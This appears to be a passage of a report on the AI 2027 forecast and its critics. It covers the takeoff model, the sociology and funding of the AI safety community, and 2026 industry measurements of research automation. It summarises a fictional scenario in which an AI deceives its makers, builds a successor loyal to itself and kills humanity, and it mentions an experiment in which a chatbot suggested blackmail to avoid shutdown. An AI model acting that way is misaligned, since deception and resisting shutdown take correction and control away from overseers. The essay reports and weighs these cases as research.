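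In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents to do its research. Chinese spies steal one of them. By mid-2027, the agents are improving OpenBrain's algorithms ten times as fast as people could alone. Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, has goals of its own, and staff find evidence that it is deceiving them. After the news leaks, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

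In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, which gains the government's trust and builds a vast robot industry. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and returns to models that reason in readable English. OpenBrain still builds a superintelligence within months, but this one obeys the committee, so a handful of people acquire enormous power.

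The decision therefore changes the superintelligence's goals and whom it serves, but hardly affects when it arrives. AI 2027 recommends neither course. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and a note to the scenario admits that the slowdown was harder to write because its writers had to reach a good outcome from a difficult position.

One company, OpenBrain, leads throughout *AI 2027*, as Yudkowsky would have expected. By early 2026, several real companies were competing for first place, so the group wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain.

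### The model behind the story

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide the path to superintelligence into four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company can run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, using 5% of its compute.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole job, including the choice of experiments.
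- A superintelligent AI researcher is much better than the best human researcher. On a scale of doublings, its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median one.
- An artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals at every intellectual task.

AI 2027 estimated how long each step would take people without AI's help or any more chips. It then divided that time by a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it.

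| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Time to the next milestone with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The figures are medians. In total, the AI systems do well over a century of human research in about a year.

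We can work through the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it would take 10 years of research, at the pace of 2025, to automate the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best. Total research would then have grown from 10 years to 15, or by a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so they multiplied by 1.5 twice more:

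15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 ≈ 19 years

With the multiplier fixed at 25, those 19 years would take about nine months, and with it fixed at 250 they would take four weeks. In the model, it rises exponentially from 25 to 250 as the work advances, which gives:

(19/25) × (1 − 1/10)/ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years

That is about three and a half months. The first quarter of the work takes about 53 days and the last quarter only nine.

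This result depends heavily on the inputs. If matching the best researcher took 10 more years instead of 5, total research would double rather than grow by half. The next step would then need 60 years of human work and take about 11 months. If the multiplier never rose above 25, the last two steps would take nine months and nearly four years. Progress would still accelerate dramatically, but governments would have much more time to react.

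### Where the multipliers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. They guessed how much each of the remaining benefits, such as smaller experiments and fewer bugs, would speed up research, multiplied the guesses to get 5.8, and chose 5.

For the superhuman AI researcher, they imagined a company whose whole staff works 30 times as fast on the same chips, so each hour of thought gets a thirtieth of the compute. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had said they would work at about 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the compute. The two authors lowered this to 40% for work on the most advanced models, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 7, which they multiplied by 3 for the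 extra copies and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher. They then roughly halved the result because copies share the same blind spots. The answer was 26, with a range of 8 to 139.

The factor of 2.5 came partly from a survey of eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A larger survey might give very different numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland also added up the separate benefits, as they had for the coder, and got 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They were open about these choices, but the final figure of 25 depends at least as much on their judgement as on the data.

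Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an *r* of about 4, compared with Davidson's central estimate of 1.2. The difference comes mainly from how they count new abilities. Researchers usually ask how much less compute today's algorithms need to match an old system. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new system, and suspected that for some abilities no amount would be enough. Davidson had already doubled his estimate to allow for this, but they thought that was not enough. They may be right, but the claim is hard to test because nobody can afford to run ten-year-old algorithms on that scale.

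### Objections to the dates

The takeoff model starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two methods to estimate when one would arrive. One method began with a test of AI research skills and added the time needed to overcome each remaining difficulty, such as working in very large programs. The other extended the trend in AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. They took the horizon, then 15 minutes at 80% reliability, to be doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years. He gave a 45% chance that the doublings would speed up even without help from AI, in which case each would take 10% less time than the last.

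In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of this method, objecting mainly to its growth curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings take a total of 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its initial length. The table shows the effect on Lifland's ten-year target, leaving out his separate allowances for AI's help and for cost.

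| Horizon in March 2025 | Time to reach ten years if doublings keep their pace | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 billionths of a second | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that could work for only 15 billionths of a second would reach the target just eight months later than the real one. The forecast therefore depends largely on the choice of curve and hardly at all on the starting measurement. Titotal also complained that the curve fitted past horizons poorly.

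Lifland and Jurkovic had given two reasons for expecting acceleration. The doubling time had been about seven months since 2019 but only three and a half since 2024. People also seem to find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks, because skills such as planning carry over. An infinite horizon is not necessarily absurd either, since an AI could in principle learn to do tasks of any length. These are fair reasons to take acceleration seriously, but they do not support the figure of 10%, and the three-and-a-half-month doubling time came from few models. Titotal's critique shows that the model could not justify a date as precise as 2027, but it does not show that a superhuman coder must come much later.

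A Lawfare article similarly objected to Aschenbrenner's dates, citing a survey in which AI researchers gave AI an even chance of automating work like their own by around 2060. The respondents may not have been typical. But the article argued that even a ten-year delay would change what governments should do, because they could fund research into the weaknesses of current methods instead of preparing for an emergency.

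### What the authors changed

In May 2025 Lifland revised both forecasting methods in *AI 2027* in response to feedback, which moved their median dates back by two years. In December, the *AI 2027* team disclosed a programming error in the model's estimate of AI's help before the superhuman coder arrived. If AI multiplied progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end, the multiplier halfway should have been 1.87, but the program used 3.06. Correcting the error delayed the superhuman coder by about nine months. The team also added a warning to both forecasts that they relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

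That month the group replaced both forecasts with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The old takeoff forecast had left out growth in computing power and treated the multipliers as certain. The new model follows computing power and research together through three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves itself with little human help. The starting milestone became the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

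The new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point. Users still have to choose how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, a setting that a commenter on titotal's critique singled out, but the new model makes that choice easier to examine. It also keeps the feedback loop, so the authors conceded more about when an explosion might start than about whether one could happen.

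### Fiction or forecast

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, said that *AI 2027* was fiction rather than science. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a scenario needs ten events, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The authors accepted that the scenario was one of many possible futures.

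In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander answers that many people had missed the forecasts published with the story, which cover compute, dates, takeoff, AI goals and security. He thinks these forecasts made the story a research-based contribution. He has a point, since titotal could hardly have criticized the growth curve without a model to examine. But the model covers the speed of research. No comparable calculation supports the committee's vote or the deaths in 2030, which are the parts readers tend to remember.

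### Objections to the mechanism

Other critics doubted that AI could speed up its own development so much. A common objection is Thorstad's bottleneck argument, that the tasks AI cannot speed up will hold back the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this assumes researchers keep doing the same work. If AI chose experiments from which it learned three times as much, progress would triple even if each experiment took as long as before. This reply is good if much better experiments exist. Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred that they do from the wide gap between average and excellent human researchers, but that gap is weak evidence of how much better than humans AI could be at choosing experiments.

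Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that fierce competition between companies was probably the main cause of progress in 2025, and that *AI 2027* gives too much weight to technical skill. It also warns against reading too much into test scores that rise sharply within a year. Companies can work on the abilities a particular test measures, so a forecast that extends the scores may overestimate progress in research as a whole. The point about competition weakens *AI 2027*'s model less, because competition also gives companies a strong reason to automate their research.

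The most complete alternative to *AI 2027*, "AI as Normal Technology", came out in the same month. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguished inventing a technology from building useful products with it, and both from the slow process of adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread even more slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill. A sudden advance in a laboratory might therefore take decades to change the economy.

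This argument has little force against the early part of the scenario. Only OpenBrain's own researchers have to adopt the superhuman coder, and they are eager to. The argument is much stronger against the race ending, in which AI builds a robot industry within a few years. The scenario's precedent is the conversion of American car factories to make bombers in the Second World War, but people already knew how to design bombers.

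Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that the danger should be measured by power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than by intelligence. People today can do far more than people could ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and institutions. They saw AI as another such tool, so a machine more intelligent than any unaided person might still be less powerful than organisations that use AI themselves. This is an objection to the claim that superintelligence would lead to a takeover, and it would stand even if *r* were well above 1. But it assumes that people have AI they can trust. In the race ending of AI 2027 they don't, because the government is relying on a system that is working against it.

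Alexander and his colleagues replied in July 2025 that language models were already spreading unusually fast, since doctors, lawyers and programmers had begun to use them without waiting for their employers to reorganise. Aschenbrenner had argued in 2024 that companies have to redesign work around a limited tool, but could give an AI that works like a remote employee the same tasks and accounts as a new recruit. If he is right, the slow spread of earlier systems is a poor guide to how fast a more capable one would spread.

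In November 2025, members of both groups published a list of points on which they agreed. They expected AI to remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI. They agreed that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon, but disagreed about how likely that was. They also agreed that an intelligence explosion inside a company, hidden from the public, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

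## What outside studies say about the group, 2010 to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor disputed the futurists' predictions, while scholars of religion, sociologists, historians and journalists have studied the futurists themselves, including what they read, who pays them and where they work. Some of these studies cover Kurzweil's admirers, some cover the rationalists (the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's site LessWrong), and some cover everyone who works on AI safety. These groups overlap, and each includes people who do not expect an intelligence explosion, so the findings apply only loosely to the futurists who do.

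### The comparison with religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for the hope that people will escape death by moving their minds into machines. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), he compares popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as the Book of Revelation. The ancient texts describe good people suffering in a world full of evil, which God will soon defeat to set up a perfect kingdom where the saved will live forever in glorified bodies. The modern books describe people suffering from bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technological evolution to rescue these people soon by letting them copy their minds into machines and live forever in a virtual world. They also expect a resurrection, in which computers simulate the dead so exactly that the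 copies count as the same people.

Geraci worked mainly from texts, but for his book *Apocalyptic AI* he also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life, according to the publisher, Oxford University Press. The parallel with the ancient writers is close, but it fits Kurzweil much better than Good or Yudkowsky. An intelligence explosion could happen without anyone copying a mind or raising the dead. The ancient writers also believed that God had settled the outcome in advance. Kurzweil's curves imply that people have almost as little choice, but Yudkowsky thinks the outcome depends on what people do before the first superintelligence exists.

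Geraci compares the West with Japan, where followers of Shinto see spiritual power in man-made objects as well as natural ones. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for robots when Japanese factories first installed them. He concludes that a society's religion affects how it receives new technology. Japan differs from the West in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of religion. But it does suggest that people can build advanced robots without expecting them to bring salvation.

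The reporter Cade Metz found religious habits among the rationalists. His New York Times article *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) draws on interviews and property records to describe Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that serves as their unofficial headquarters. Every Tuesday people meet there to discuss the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Every December hundreds of members celebrate the winter solstice with songs about technology and warnings about extinction. A theologian told Metz that religion is text, story and ritual, and that the rationalists have all three. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, the blogger ZMD complained to Metz that he had pushed the religious angle too hard for a news article. The complaint has some merit, since political movements also have founding texts, songs and study groups.

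"Cult" is a more serious charge. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes several small rationalist groups whose members harmed one another, and reports that most of those members were mentally ill, unemployed, nearly homeless or in otherwise precarious situations. The label fits such groups better than it fits thousands of people who read the same blogs. It is also used as a political attack. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's gate, the investor Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", as Religion News Service reports in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Yudkowsky and most other advocates of AI safety condemned the attack on Altman's home.

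Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, thinks that the resemblance to religion counts against the predictions, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, though he notes that Kurzweil and Moravec point to real technical achievements. The long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to begin with a low probability, particularly if a prophet offers nothing we can check. But we can't use that record to work out whether the returns to research are above 1. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction a year after reading about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells, in which a terrible war leads to a golden age. The chain reaction worked, even though the novel's plot resembles the Book of Revelation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay about why people so often expect technology to destroy civilisation, likewise acknowledges that each prediction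 has its own reasoning, which we should judge separately.

The resemblance to religion is more useful for explaining which claims get little scrutiny. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the group and now one of its fiercest critics, grew up as an evangelical Christian and has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Someone who gets purpose or comfort from a belief has less reason to look for its weak points. The group has argued for years about takeoff speeds and the returns to research, but its members have put much less work into checking whether a superintelligence could abolish death or settle the galaxy, which are the claims closest to religious hopes.

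### How the community produces agreement

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied how the field recruits people and decides what counts as knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and methods of producing knowledge. Much of this community grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

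They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a university club that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds forums that debate the future of AI, and decides on a career reducing its risks. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her main decisions also influences companies, universities, journalists and governments.

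Each part of this process is normal for a young field, and medical charities also pay for prizes, conferences and student grants. The difficulty comes when the parts reinforce one another, as when forecasts of early AGI persuade people to give money and change careers, and some of that money pays for more forecasts. A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), cites the Ahmed study on the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and the risk that its members all come to think alike.

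This affects how much weight outsiders should give to agreement within the group. Suppose twenty organisations each estimate a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. Their agreement is fairly good evidence if they reached this figure separately, but if eighteen of them relied on the other two, there are only two independent estimates. People who find the arguments unconvincing also tend to leave or never join, so a large majority of members would probably agree even if the arguments were poor. The same is true of communities of sceptics.

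In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as biased software. They searched the papers of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for keywords from each field, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Fewer than 10% of the remaining 6,442 papers contained keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about half if safety and ethics authors had been paired at random. More than 85% of the connections between the fields came from 5% of the papers.

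The divide is probably real, but these figures don't measure it precisely for the intelligence-explosion futurists. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, where the group publishes much of its work, and they counted research on the reliability of ordinary AI systems as safety research. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields at some point. Many researchers therefore know something about the other field, even if they rarely write papers with people in it.

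Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Sonia Joseph, a researcher at McGill University and Meta, told Metz that training programmes such as MATS, which runs each summer at Lighthaven, are a more important way into AI safety than academia. Review on forums can still be rigorous. Titotal's critique of *AI 2027*, posted on the group's own forums, examined the model more thoroughly than many academic referees would have. But forecasters don't have to answer such a critique before publishing, and a newspaper may already have reported the forecast by the time the critique appears.

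### Funders and careers

The group's money comes from a few very rich people. According to The New York Times, the rationalists and effective altruists have put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies, laboratories and think tanks that aim to build AI and make it safe. The biggest funders include Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI 30 million dollars, and Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 the foundation gave 55 million dollars to start a centre at Georgetown University that advises the American government on technology and security.

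The OpenAI grant shows how much can depend on trust and reputation. Open Philanthropy's announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose these ties, but doing so did not make the decision independent. Daniela Amodei is now the president of Anthropic, and her husband Karnofsky joined the company in 2025.

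For most of 2022, the group expected to be far richer. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an effective altruist, and his Future Fund planned to give away between 100 million and a billion dollars that year. Its small staff included Aschenbrenner, and MacAskill advised it. The fund had committed about 160 million dollars by September. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's whole team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for stealing 8 billion dollars from his customers. It is hard to put one figure on the group's loss because some recipients already had their money and others had to give it back. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, bought Lighthaven for 16.5 million dollars with help from Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's money paid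 the deposit, and Lightcone later returned it under a court settlement.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 after relations broke down with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds". Lack of money was not the main reason, as Open Philanthropy had offered the institute up to about 13.4 million pounds over three years in 2018. The closure is not evidence for or against the arguments in *Superintelligence*, but it left the group more dependent on private non-profits and AI companies, where academic philosophers have less influence.

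People move among these organisations in every direction:

| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | the Georgetown centre, which he founded | the White House in 2021, then the research organisation RAND in 2022 |
| Jade Leung | a governance group at the Future of Humanity Institute, then OpenAI | the British government's AI Safety Institute |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then his own alignment non-profit | the American government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 |
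| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic in 2025 |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Anthropic, which he left in 2022 | Palisade Research, a non-profit he founded |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, which he left in 2024 | the AI Futures Project |

These cases don't show how common such moves are, but the people involved have held important positions. In November 2023, OpenAI board members with ties to the rationalists and effective altruists removed Altman as chief executive. Investors and most of the staff backed him, and he returned within days.

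For about a decade, the donors mainly tried to persuade universities, companies and officials. More recently they have paid for appeals to the public, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes. The YouTube videos that ControlAI, a British non-profit, made itself got about 8,000 views in total over 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content.

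The creator Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. People who learn about AI from such videos will mostly see the most dramatic results, and few of the dull experiments in which a model behaved well.

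### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping beliefs and movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to help bring about the singularity, cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread into space, and longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argued that these ideas drive the race to build AGI and descend from eugenics. They used the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper.

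Their argument begins with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Later transhumanists hoped to improve people through technology instead, and Gebru and Torres connect the other six movements to transhumanism through shared members and ideas. They argue that discriminatory attitudes also survived, above all a preoccupation with IQ. A message that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' email list in the 1990s is direct evidence of this in at least one important case. He wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the message.

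The ideas grouped under the acronym have more varied origins than it implies. Effective altruism began largely as a campaign to get people to give more to the global poor. Good's argument came out of early computing and brain science, and it doesn't depend on any view about human breeding. The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI gives some support to the thesis that these ideas drive the race to AGI, but the thesis doesn't explain why so much ordinary investment followed once language models began to make money.

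In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan accepts part of the thesis and compares the bundle to liberal democracy. Republicans and Democrats disagree about most things, but a medieval peasant would notice that they both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many advocates of AI safety think it could kill everyone or make us immortal.

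Torres replies that this is a family dispute, and that family disputes can be vicious. The philosopher Seth Lazar considers the idea of TESCREAL highly polemical and says it leaves out much of the history of AI. Torres answers that the ideas are outrageous and dangerous enough to justify being upset.

A claim's bad origins or resemblance to religion don't show that it is false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of the statistics of correlation while studying heredity, and both were committed eugenicists. Scientists still use correlation because it works. Brennan makes a related point about longtermism, that anyone who expects AI to kill everybody within 30 years has reason to worry, whether or not they care about people who will live in a million years. Whether AI is likely to do so is a factual question that nobody can answer from the history of eugenics.

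But the ancestry might help explain why some members take for granted that intelligence is a single quantity, and that a machine can have ten or a thousand times as much of it. People who already think in terms of IQ may find this natural. The assumption matters to Good's original argument, but much less to Chalmers' version, which is based on programming ability, or to the economists' models.

Gebru and Torres also have an objection that doesn't depend on the group's intellectual descent from eugenicists. Engineers test a product by checking whether it does its job safely, and nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do every job. This is a serious difficulty for alignment.

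The science writer Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, criticises many of the same people in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He read their work, interviewed outside experts and visited Trajan House, a centre for effective altruists in Oxford. Kirkus Reviews reports that he found many of their plans neither feasible nor desirable and blames groupthink in the technology industry for the lack of scepticism. The political scientist Karpf, in a favourable review titled *Book Review*, adds that Becker documents how thinkers such as Bostrom and MacAskill support technology billionaires and are supported by them. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, in chapter notes also titled *More Everything Forever*, called the book a now familiar leftist critique.

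Becker's strongest arguments are about physics. He argues that a self-sustaining colony on Mars is effectively impossible because the planet has too much radiation, too little gravity, no air and poisonous soil. This is good evidence against one of the futures the group imagines, but it has little bearing on whether AI can automate AI research.

### The charge of commercial interest

Many critics think talk of superintelligence mainly serves AI companies. A firm that says its product may soon outthink humanity is also telling investors that the product is extremely valuable. Gebru and Torres add that a company can escape blame for the harm its products already do by calling itself an AI safety organisation. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they went on building more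 powerful systems.

Some in the industry also make a version of the charge. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included Moskovitz and Tallinn. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning consumers against the technology. OpenAI's involvement counts against the claim that fear of superintelligence is good for business, because the company would have little reason to back a campaign against people who spread that fear if it helped the company.

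Some of those people have given up jobs or risked money over their views, which people who only wanted to advertise the technology would be unlikely to do. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead the company's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Company employees published another open letter in July 2026.

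These examples are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still be useful to a company. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks, and Aschenbrenner had his investment fund. The group's claims differ in what they cost the companies. A forecast that AI will soon do the work of millions of researchers costs them nothing and may attract investors, so it deserves careful checking when the forecaster owns shares in them. An international halt, such as the one Yudkowsky demands, would destroy most of the companies' value, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for demanding one.

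Another common complaint is that fear of extinction distracts people from present harms. The public does not seem very distracted. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing experts who work on AI safety, found that people rank extinction lowest among their worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. The complaint may apply more to officials. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money for the opposing camps had polarised the field and undermined policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

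Kokotajlo denies that he and his colleagues raise the alarm to help the companies, but concedes that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. This is the most plausible form of the charge because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic, or a donor who owns part of it, can sincerely fear superintelligence and still prefer rules that Anthropic could accept.

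## Measurements inside the AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Most AI research happens inside the companies that build AI, so anyone studying how much AI speeds up that research depends on them for data. Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish regular figures in 2026, and in November METR reported on eleven weeks it spent examining Anthropic's internal data. Estimates of AI's effect range from about 1.3 times to 12 times, largely because they measure different things.

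### Time horizons

The longest record of AI progress is METR's series of time horizons. Ordinary tests stop measuring progress once AI systems ace them, and scores on one test can't be compared with scores on its harder replacement. As Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR addressed this by combining three sets of tasks. They range from software steps that take a person one second to research problems on which experts can still make progress after eight hours. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

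| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's table of January 2026. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but later estimates put the recent doubling time at around four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow because companies had been rapidly increasing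 their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and could not keep up that pace once it took up a large part of their computing budgets.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's original estimates of that model's horizon, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and only 27 minutes at 80%. A company therefore cannot hand the model five-hour jobs without checking the results. The article also notes that the test covered only 14 samples. If a model has an even chance on each of 14 tasks, luck alone will typically move its score by about 13 percentage points. On the curve for Opus 4.5, success falls by about 9 points each time task length doubles, so a 13-point error changes the horizon almost threefold.

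The problem gets worse as models improve. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has no tasks long enough to find the length at which the model would fail half the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to make because experts have to be paid to spend days or weeks on each one. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The series therefore stops giving reliable measurements in 2026, when people most want to know whether progress has accelerated.

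### What the companies report

In June 2026 Anthropic reported in "When AI builds itself" that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is a big change in how engineers work, but it is weak evidence of how much faster they get results. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes 100 while Claude writes another 400, Claude's share is 80%, but the extra 400 lines could be worth anything from nothing to a great deal.

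Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, comes closer to measuring research. It sorts the company's AI research and development by how much of the work Claude does. In August, Claude "led" 26% of it under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. The index also doesn't show whether Claude leads the work that matters most.

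OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), this means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Agents, which are AI systems that work through a task on their own, still rarely did high-level planning. More than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

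A second report followed in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

| OpenAI's measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Agents' success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| The same at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

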